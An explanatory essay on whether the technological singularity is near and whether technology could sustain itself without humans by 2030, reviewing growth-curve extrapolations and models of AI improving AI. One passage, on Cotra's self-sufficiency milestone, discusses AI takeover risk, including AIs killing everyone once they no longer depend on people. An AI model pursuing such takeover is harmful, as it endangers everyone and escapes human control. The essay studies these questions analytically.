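# Is the technological singularity near, and could technology maintain itself without humans before 2030?

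## What do "singularity" and "self-maintaining technology" mean?

The technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which technology exceeds human intellect. For decades it mostly interested mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a small circle of futurists, but the heads of AI companies now talk about it too. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity". Self-maintaining technology would keep itself going without people to mine the ore, run the power stations or replace broken parts. One reply to claims like Altman's is that technology still needs people for this work. On this view, it will still need them across most of the economy at the end of 2029.

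Whether the two claims conflict, as they seem to, depends on how each term is defined, and "singularity" has acquired several meanings over almost seventy years.

### Where the word came from

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The account is a single sentence with no date, and it follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose interest in science. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so it does not settle towards any limit. Ulam did not explain how seriously anyone meant the metaphor. He also did not mention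 thinking machines in that sentence, although von Neumann had worked for years on computers and the theory of automata.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since that work includes designing machines, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

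Good's definition requires a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, which people now call superintelligence. That is some way beyond the point where machines first overtake humans, though Good thought the gap was small. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. His argument is about design, not manufacture. He imagined the machine improving itself "by acquiring new equipment" but left open who would make the equipment, so people might still be needed in factories after such a machine is invented.

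Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with machines more intelligent than humans. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four routes to them: computers that "awake", large networks that awake together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, which had improved very steadily for decades, so he expected the event within thirty years. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after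 2030.

That window closes a year after the deadline for self-maintaining technology, since "before 2030" means by 31 December 2029. Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity didn't arrive. If nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s. The world would get some very powerful machines and a golden age, but also an end of progress.

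### Three meanings in one word

Vinge's essay contains the three senses of "singularity" that later writers conflate: technology exceeds human intellect, progress becomes explosive ("an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control"), and the future becomes unpredictable because "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He mostly presents these in causal order, with superhuman minds speeding up progress and faster progress making the future unpredictable. But in one passage he says the essence of the Singularity is superhumanity, and in a later one he says it is the intellectual runaway.

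Anders Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and found writers mixing them so freely that some critics wanted to drop the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who helped popularise the idea of an intelligence explosion, sorted the field into three schools and noted that their mild claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. The mild claims are that change accelerates, that smarter minds would make a stranger world, and that smarter minds could build still smarter ones. As an example of the conflict, anyone who extends a smooth curve of computer progress to 2099 assumes that the world after superhuman AI is predictable and that such AI does not change the curve.

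Simple models also show that one sense of "singularity" can apply without another. Sandberg gives one in which machines overtake people without any acceleration. Let human intelligence stay fixed at $X$ and let machine intelligence grow linearly, $Y(t) = a + bt$. The lines cross at $t = (X - a)/b$, and the rate of progress does not change then or afterward. Onlookers might still be startled, because people are poor at telling apart levels of ability far below their own. The machines would seem stuck at "stupid" for a long time and then pass quickly through the narrow human range. Explosive progress without superhuman machines is just as easy to conceive, and is roughly what Ulam reported. Some models of long-run economic growth shoot to infinity even though they include only people and tools.

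The strong version of the claim that a singularity would make the future unpredictable rests on an analogy with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it does. But even a weak player can predict with great confidence that he will lose. Some facts about a world with superhuman minds should likewise remain predictable, such as that computers will need electricity. Vinge (2005), in a talk explaining his choice of word, made a more modest claim than in his essay. He said that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite, and that what lies beyond a technological singularity is "less knowable" than what came before. He described the essential change as creativity and intellect surpassing that of present-day humans.

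From here on, "singularity" means technology exceeding human intellect, the first sense above. "Intelligence explosion" means explosive growth caused by AI improving AI, and "hyperbolic growth" means a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Altman's remark of July 2026 shows why the definition matters. He went on to describe a single continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to accelerating change than to technology overtaking human intellect.

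Even the plain sense is imprecise, because it doesn't specify which tasks count or which humans set the standard. Pocket calculators, for example, exceed human intellect at long division. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

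### Power, repair and replacement

Self-maintaining technology means machines that power, repair and replace themselves indefinitely with no human work. A solar-powered weather station on a mountain can power itself for years, but a technician still has to climb up when the wind gauge jams. Replacement is the hardest of the three because batteries and panels wear out, as do the machines that make them and the machines that make those machines. "Indefinitely" rules out any system that runs only until its spare parts are used up. "No human work" covers mental as well as manual work, so a plant with nobody on the floor but an engineer watching it from another city does not qualify.

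In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Cotra proposed a milestone stricter than self-maintenance. An AI population is self-sufficient if, were every human being to die suddenly, the AIs and their physical infrastructure could go on making more copies of the AIs indefinitely. A fleet of machines that exactly replaced its losses forever would be self-maintaining but would fail her test.

According to Cotra, just to keep running, the AIs would have to operate robots that maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them. To multiply, they could at first run more copies on the same hardware by making their code more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would have to expand physically by mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and constructing new buildings and power sources for the chips. In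 the longer term, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra's milestone depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI could run every power plant on Earth, but people still did that work. If they all died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy the robots it needed before the grid failed. Cotra considers this dependence a strength of the definition because she expects companies to automate the AI industry about as soon as they can. That expectation is contestable, and forecasts of self-sufficiency differ by decades. She wants the milestone because of the risk of AI takeover, since AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

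Nobody can run the test. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are widespread, a few people still do odd jobs, and no one is sure how much those people matter.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A later post on Planned Obsolescence uses three thresholds to divide the range between total dependence on people and none. Each compares a sector's actual output with what it would produce without any people, or without any machines.

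Machines reach adequacy when they can produce something without people, however little. Farming is nowhere near that point. Without tractors and combine harvesters, yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent, to what medieval peasants managed. Without people, yields would fall by 100 per cent, because nobody would operate the machines. The two losses add up to more than the whole harvest because people and machines each make the other more productive.

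At parity, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. People may still be better at many important subtasks, but their labour as a whole contributes less than the machines do. Supremacy is the point where removing the people *raises* output. Chess has already reached this point. For someone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar, a computer alone beats a computer with a human partner. A human who defers to the machine on every move does no harm, but is "pure deadweight", in Cotra's phrase.

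If $h$ is the share of output lost without the people and $m$ is the share lost without the machines, then adequacy means $h < 1$, parity means $m > h$, and supremacy means $h < 0$. In farming, $h$ is exactly 1. A sector cannot lose more than all its output, so $m$ cannot exceed 1, and the sector cannot reach parity before it reaches adequacy.

Cotra applies the scale mainly to two sectors, AI research and AI production. By AI production she means everything that goes into building and running AI, including chips, chip factories, the makers of their equipment and power plants. AI research bears mainly on the singularity, and AI production on self-maintenance. The two sectors could reach the thresholds years apart.

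Adequacy in production is a weaker condition than self-maintenance. Suppose each machine in a population makes $a$ new machines a year, and a fraction $d$ of the population breaks down for good each year. Adequacy requires only $a > 0$, while self-maintenance requires $a \geq d$ and Cotra's self-sufficiency requires $a > d$. A chip industry without people that replaced one chip for every ten that burned out would be adequate, even though its stock of chips would shrink towards zero.

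### One site and the whole chain

A single unattended site is little evidence that technology can maintain itself, because the site's inputs come from somewhere else. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra brings up today's almost fully automated factories, where a person still picks things up and puts them down. Lee replies that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the part of the job that robots can't, and someone else has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to connect the fibre. These jobs are scattered over the world, so gathering all the necessary people in one place would not work.

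A "broad area" therefore means all the connected industries and places that advanced technology draws on, from the mine to the chip to the power plant, rather than one factory, site or program. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra did not offer a boundary; she expects general-purpose robots to take on the long tail of jobs, however far it extends. She estimates that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population, but calls this a guess and says she would like a detailed map of who does what.

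### Neither idea entails the other

The singularity could happen without technology that maintains itself. A superintelligence running in data centres could prove theorems, design drugs and outthink every human expert while still depending on electricians to look after its power supply and technicians to remove its dead drives. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a similar scenario, in which AI-driven improvements in software are enough on their own for rapid and accelerating progress, and chip production is probably the last part of the process to be automated. Cotra and Lee discuss a starker case, in which an AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee, who is much more sceptical than Cotra about robots, thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people do.

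Conversely, technology could maintain itself without being intelligent. Bacteria have no intellect, yet they copy themselves within hours from common elements. An artificial equivalent that fed itself and replaced its own losses would be self-maintaining technology. Cotra imagines something similar, microscopic machines built from carbon and oxygen, as hardware that AI might eventually run on. Inventing such machines might well take a superhuman mind, but they could then keep copying themselves even if no intelligence remained on Earth.

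The two claims are still linked by cause and effect. Superhuman AI might work out how to automate the mines and factories quickly, and a shortage of chips or electricity that only people can relieve might delay superhuman AI. Without such a link, someone can consistently expect the singularity next year and accept that technology will still need people to maintain it in 2029. AI's dependence on human workers is a stronger objection to Vinge's bolder claim that "the human era will be ended" shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives, because the human era has not ended if an AI would lose power when electricians stopped coming to work.

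## Do long-run growth curves point to a singularity about now?

The oldest argument for a near date fits a formula to a very long record of human history, such as the number of people alive in each century, and extrapolates it. This requires no knowledge of AI. For several such records, the formula reaches infinity, in some cases in the late 2020s. One of the dates, 13 November 2026, has just passed.

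### Why some curves reach infinity on a date

A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage every year. It then satisfies $dx/dt = ax$ and always takes the same time to double, $\ln 2/a$, which is about 35 years at 2 per cent a year. It eventually passes any given number, but it is finite on every date.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the quantity. The simplest case is

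$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x^2}{C}, \qquad\text{which has the solution}\qquad x = \frac{C}{T-t}.$$

As the time $t$ approaches the date $T$, the denominator shrinks to zero and $x$ grows without limit. $x$ doubles whenever $T-t$ halves, so each doubling takes half the remaining time. With 100 years to go, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into the century. Past $T$ the formula gives negative numbers, so it cannot describe what comes afterwards.

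### Doomsday on Friday the thirteenth

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Crowding slows the growth of a fruit fly population in a milk bottle because the flies compete for food, but they supposed that a larger human population might grow faster because people talk to one another and cooperate. As Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a population can grow exponentially without this kind of interaction, but for its growth rate to rise with size, its members have to affect each other, for instance by copying inventions. Two isolated tribes that each grow at 1 per cent a year still grow at 1 per cent if you count them as one.

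The authors fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is nearly the plain hyperbola. The typical error was about 7 per cent, over two thousand years that included the fall of Rome and the Black Death. For the year 2000, 26.87 years remain, $26.87^{0.99}$ is about 26.0, and the formula gives 6.9 billion people.

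| Year | Formula | Actual population (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* pointed out that in 1994, half-way to the predicted doomsday, world population was still slightly above the formula's forecast. But growth had stopped accelerating as the formula requires a quarter of a century earlier. The formula requires a growth rate of $0.99/(2026.87-t)$, which is 1.7 per cent in 1968, 3 per cent in 1994 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Population grew faster than the formula required in the 1960s, and the resulting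 lead over the forecast hid the slowdown for about thirty years. Checking such a forecast therefore requires looking at the growth rate as well as the level.

More people still meant more inventions, but the wealth from those inventions stopped leading to more children. For most of history, a better way to grow wheat ended up feeding more people at much the same standard of living. In the last century or so, people in most of the world have used their gains to live better and have had fewer children.

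Von Foerster probably didn't expect his prediction to come true. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the date was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, also reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster expected social or ecological limits to hold population down. Still, the paper contains a serious-looking argument that the date was firm. Von Foerster and his coauthors calculated that, with the data of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If population growth really were hyperbolic, the predicted date would be expected to stay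 stable as data accumulated.

### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, bases his forecast on the growth of technology instead of population. In his "law of accelerating returns", he argues that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to make the next, so the stages get shorter. Progress in any single method of computing follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. But engineers have always moved on to another method, from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so computing as a whole has kept getting cheaper. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045.

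Kurzweil uses "Singularity" to mean a merger of human and machine intelligence that transforms what people are capable of. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report published by ma.hu in September, reports that he still holds to his dates of about 2029 and 2045, and expects a millionfold gain in intelligence by the second. The point where technology exceeds human intellect is closer to the first. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published in November, he describes AI as "a way of us expanding who we are" and expects that expansion to be exponential.

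An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so Kurzweil's dates, unlike von Foerster's, depend on choosing a threshold for the curve to cross. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026) reports that in 1999 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI would arrive once technology could perform a trillion operations a second, which he expected in 2029. The economist William Nordhaus cites estimates of around $10^{18}$ operations a second for the human brain, a million times more. Between 2007 and 2016 the fastest supercomputers sped up by 82 per cent a year. At that rate, raising the threshold a millionfold delays the predicted date by 23 years.

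Crossing the threshold is also not enough on its own. A supercomputer passed $10^{18}$ operations a second in 2022, and its owners used it largely for scientific simulations. The curve doesn't measure what programmers manage to do with that speed. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, calls Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, the key to Kurzweil's case. That seems right, but it makes the case weaker than the smoothness of the curve suggests, because the curve is good evidence about the price of computing and only indirect evidence about intelligence.

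### Counting milestones

Kurzweil also plotted the major turning points of cosmic and human history, which seem to come closer together toward the present. Much of his data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had combined thirteen sources into a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang through multicellular life, agriculture and the printing press to the Internet. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently drew up a similar list that begins with life on Earth. In 2018 another Russian scholar, Andrey Korotayev, fitted hyperbolas to both lists. In his fits, the rate of new milestones becomes infinite around 2029 for Modis's list and around 2027 for Panov's. These two dates and von Foerster's 2026 fall within about three years of each other.

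The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people chose the milestones by hand. From the invention of writing onwards, Modis's milestones lie 4,907, 2,437, 1,440, 539, 223, 100, 50 and 5 years before the year 2000. Apart from the last, each is very roughly half as far from 2000 as the one before. This spacing fits a hyperbola, but it also fits the way people remember recent events in more detail. The list has separate twentieth-century entries for the age of electricity, the atomic age and the Internet, but a single entry for the rise of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests. A scholar with the same habit in 1500 would have found history converging on a date soon afterwards. Panov's list is little help as a check, since two people who have read the same history tend to pick the same events.

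Korotayev takes 2029 as a likely turning point after which change slows down, rather than a date when progress becomes infinite. Modis goes further and argues that no singularity is coming. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he treats all 28 milestones as equally important and assumes that each one's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next. Halving the gap between milestones therefore doubles the complexity added. He then fits an exponential and a logistic curve to the results. The logistic is an S-curve that starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling.

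The exponential and logistic curves fit about equally well except at the most recent point, where the exponential runs too high. They are hard to tell apart because the gap between them is small at first. If a logistic curve has reached a fraction $p$ of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start is higher by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. The exponential is 1 per cent higher when the logistic curve is at a hundredth of its ceiling, 11 per cent higher at a tenth, and twice as high at half. Nobody knows the importance of an event such as the Cambrian explosion precisely enough to detect a gap of 11 per cent. Early data also cannot rule out that a hyperbolic trend will level off later.

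After the Internet, the exponential fit put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic fit puts the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis takes the absence of all five as evidence against a singularity. The exponential forecast is hyperbolic in calendar time, because Modis measures time by milestone number instead of by year. Its gaps shrink from about 6.5 years to 3.1 and then 1.5, so infinitely many milestones would arrive before 2022. Korotayev got 2029 from the same list, so the fitting method alone shifts the date by more than seven years, about twice the spread of the three dates that seemed to agree.

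Modis's claim that milestones are missing depends on his own judgment. He sees nothing since the mid-1990s on the scale of nuclear energy or DNA, but someone else might nominate the smartphone or modern AI. He allows that achievements in AI, robotics and other fields could together make up the milestone of 2033.

### World output and a date that moves

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt at this kind of extrapolation. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it was a better indicator of humanity's capacity to innovate than population. His main series begins in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion, which is four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars.

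A toy economy illustrates the feedback behind the model. It has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose people reinvest enough over a generation to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36. Technology causes the acceleration, because an idea that one factory uses is still available to all the others.

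Roodman compressed all this into one equation. Informally,

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = sY^{B} + \delta + \text{random shocks},$$

where $Y$ is world product, $s$ reflects how much of it people reinvest and $\delta$ covers depreciation. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential on average. If $B$ is positive, growth speeds up with size and $Y$ can reach infinity. He estimated $B$ at 0.55, so a doubling of the economy multiplies the first term by about 1.5. Starting from 2019, the median date of explosion was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Tom Davidson, a colleague, worked out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives an even chance of the world economy growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

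Other reasonable choices change the date. Going back a million years gives 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the data after 1950 are by decade or by year. Using population alone gives 2175. Changing where the series ends is more damaging to the forecast. With data only up to 2000, the preferred series gave a median of 2031, and adding the data through 2019 moved it to 2047. Unlike the fixed doomsday that von Foerster's imaginary forecasters closed in on, Roodman's date moved later almost as fast as time passed.

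The reason is that growth has been slower and steadier in recent decades than the model predicts. Roodman tested this by fitting the model to the data before a given year and then checking where that year's output fell in the predicted range. Output was near the top of the range in the nineteenth century and near the bottom since 1990. So the model predicts too little output during the industrial revolution and too much in the present, the two periods most relevant to a third acceleration.

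Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either, because inventions take time to spread and production uses up natural resources. When he added a depletable resource to a simulated economy, the take-off turned into a collapse. He thinks the human system is unstable and could either take off or collapse, and that if the long-run pattern continues, AI is the most plausible cause of the next growth explosion.

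### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looks for early signs of a singularity in current US statistics instead of extrapolating from ten thousand years of data. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, so he is asking about explosive growth and only indirectly about machines exceeding human intellect.

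His argument turns on whether computing can replace other inputs. People can't eat electronic output, and production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. If businesses can easily substitute computing for those things, it takes a growing share of all inputs as it gets cheaper, and growth accelerates without limit. If they can't, the slower-growing inputs limit growth, and further progress in computing eventually stops mattering. The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of one, above which a fall in the relative price of computing raises its share of total costs. In a simulated economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and capital that became 10 per cent more effective every year, growth exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years.

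Nordhaus applied six tests:

- The elasticity between labour and capital was close to one, and the data could not settle which side of it.
- Productivity growth had not accelerated. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014.
- Capital's share of national income was rising, as the theory requires, but at about half a percentage point a year. It would reach 80 per cent, the level at which growth took off in the simulation, around 2100.
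- The ratio of capital to output had been falling slowly, when it should have been climbing ever faster.
- Information capital was a growing share of all capital, but more than a century from dominating it.
- Errors in measurement did not seem to be hiding a boom, because productivity was not surging in the industries that use information technology.

Nordhaus found four negative or ambiguous results and two weakly positive ones, and he put the singularity a century or more away. The negative results are good evidence that no economic explosion was under way when the data ended, around 2015. The evidence for his estimate of a century or more is much weaker, because he extended slow trends at their current pace. If the theory is right, those trends speed up as the singularity approaches, so his method overstates the wait. It also leaves out any change in what computers can do, and nearly all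 of the recent progress in AI came after 2015.

### Could AI repair the broken feedback?

Defenders of the long-run curves have a reply to the failure of 1968. Davidson points out that economic models in which people produce the ideas are consistent with the lack of acceleration since about 1880. In those models, growth speeds up when more output leads to more people and stops speeding up when that link breaks. AI could restore the link without a change in birth rates. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a company can spend its income on chips and electricity, run more copies and get more ideas. Raising and training a new human researcher takes more than twenty years, whereas copying a program takes minutes once the hardware exists.

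This is a good reason not to treat the steady growth of the last two centuries as a law of nature, but it doesn't help much with predicting a date. Von Foerster's 2026 and Roodman's 2047 depend on how fast people used food to raise more children and savings to build more workshops over thousands of years. The speed of a loop that runs through data centres would depend on the price of chips and on how much each round of research improves the next, and medieval census figures contain no information about either. So even if AI does restart hyperbolic growth, we can't use the old curves to predict whether it does so in 2028 or 2060, and a singularity in the late 2020s would match Korotayev's dates mostly by luck.

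The loop also depends on the physical economy. In the standard growth models that Roodman started from, output can't grow explosively if an important input grows only at a fixed pace. Human labour is such an input for as long as chip plants need technicians and power lines need repair crews. An explosion of world output before 2030 would therefore require machines to take over most of that work within about three years. Sceptics about self-maintaining technology deny something close to this. A singularity in the plain sense could happen before machines take over that work.

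## Could AI that improves AI set off an explosion?

Most people who expect the singularity within a few years have in mind a loop inside AI companies, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then do more of the work of building the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the loop into two parts: better AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. Such feedback is common in technology. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, for instance, and chips have improved for decades without a runaway acceleration. Whether AI sets off an explosion depends on how strong the loop is.

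### From Good to Chalmers

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also design better machines. His argument leaves out how large the later improvements are and how long they take. If each machine designed a successor 1 per cent better than itself, but each design took twice as long as the one before, starting with one year for the first, the machines would be only about 6 per cent better than the original after a century.

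The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the best human by at least as much as the best human exceeds a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
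3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He also defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so someone can accept the whole argument and expect none of it to happen before 2030.

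Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people make the AI. Having children produces human-level minds but offers no way to make better ones, while machine learning can be extended with a better algorithm or more training. The singularity in the plain sense needs only these two premises, because it arrives with AI+.

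The explosion depends on the third. Yampolskiy (2017) explains in *The Singularity May Be Near* that Chalmers supports it by mathematical induction. If every system can build a slightly more capable one, then enough generations will produce a superintelligent system. The induction assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. A machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent has to be at least 10 per cent better at designing machines. If it is only 5 per cent better, the gains may shrink from one generation to the next. Economists can roughly estimate this effect because they have long studied whether ordinary research gets harder as knowledge grows.

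### A model of research

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $S$ is the level of AI software, roughly the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, $R$ is research effort and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help when working at the same time. At $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the workforce makes progress only about 50% faster, because people duplicate work and have to coordinate. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. At $\beta = 0$, a team of fixed size improves software by the same percentage every year. At any higher value, the percentage falls as the software gets better.

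While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $S$. Putting $R = cS$ into the equation gives

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k'\,S^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \text{so the growth rate is}\qquad k'\,S^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

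The growth rate rises with $S$ only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if $\beta$ is larger, the growth rate falls. Each doubling takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the last.

If $\lambda - \beta = 0.2$ and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1. All the doublings together take $12/(1-0.8706)$, or about 93 months, at which point the formula reaches infinity. If $\lambda - \beta = -0.2$, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the growth rate keeps falling.

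| Improvement in software | Months at λ − β = 0.2 | Months at λ − β = 0 | Months at λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 32-fold | 46 | 60 | 81 |
| 1,024-fold | 70 | 120 | 242 |
| About a millionfold | 87 | 240 | 1,210 |
| Without limit | 93 | Never | Never |

The length of the first doubling matters as much as the exponents. If it is 3 months instead of 12, every figure in the table shrinks to a quarter. The runaway case then comes after about 23 months, and even the fizzle case reaches a thousandfold improvement in about five years. These times all start from the day AI takes over the research, which has not happened yet.

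Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes this software loop from two others, one through chip design and one through chip manufacture. The software loop needs no new factories, only people to keep the existing data centres running.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that $S$ in such models measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the equation strictly describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord thinks this may be a lower bound on what could happen, since the AI could also look for ways to become smarter. But he notes that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at tasks with no clear way to score the results.

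### Is the ratio above one?

Nobody has good separate measurements of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, but we can estimate their ratio, $r = \lambda/\beta$, from historical data. Growth accelerates when $r$ is above 1. If software has improved at a steady rate $g_S$ while research effort grew at a rate $g_R$, the equation gives $\lambda g_R = \beta g_S$, so $r = g_S/g_R$. This ratio is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

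The most useful measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and covers image recognition between 2012 and 2022. The computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reports the result as $r = 1.4$, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data, not computing power, and the programs for chess, linear programming and logic puzzles mostly don't use deep learning.

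*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds estimates for language models, and the plausible range again includes values above and below 1. Counting papers is a crude measure of effort. For example, counting only papers on language processing misses ideas from the rest of AI.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the figure for image recognition and adjust it for a future in which AI does the research and the stock of chips stays fixed.

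| Adjustment | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Companies improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware means fewer easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

They give the final estimate a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 per cent. These are the best estimates available, but the adjustments first multiply the measured figure by nearly three and then divide it by more than three, so the final result of just above 1 depends more on judgment than on data.

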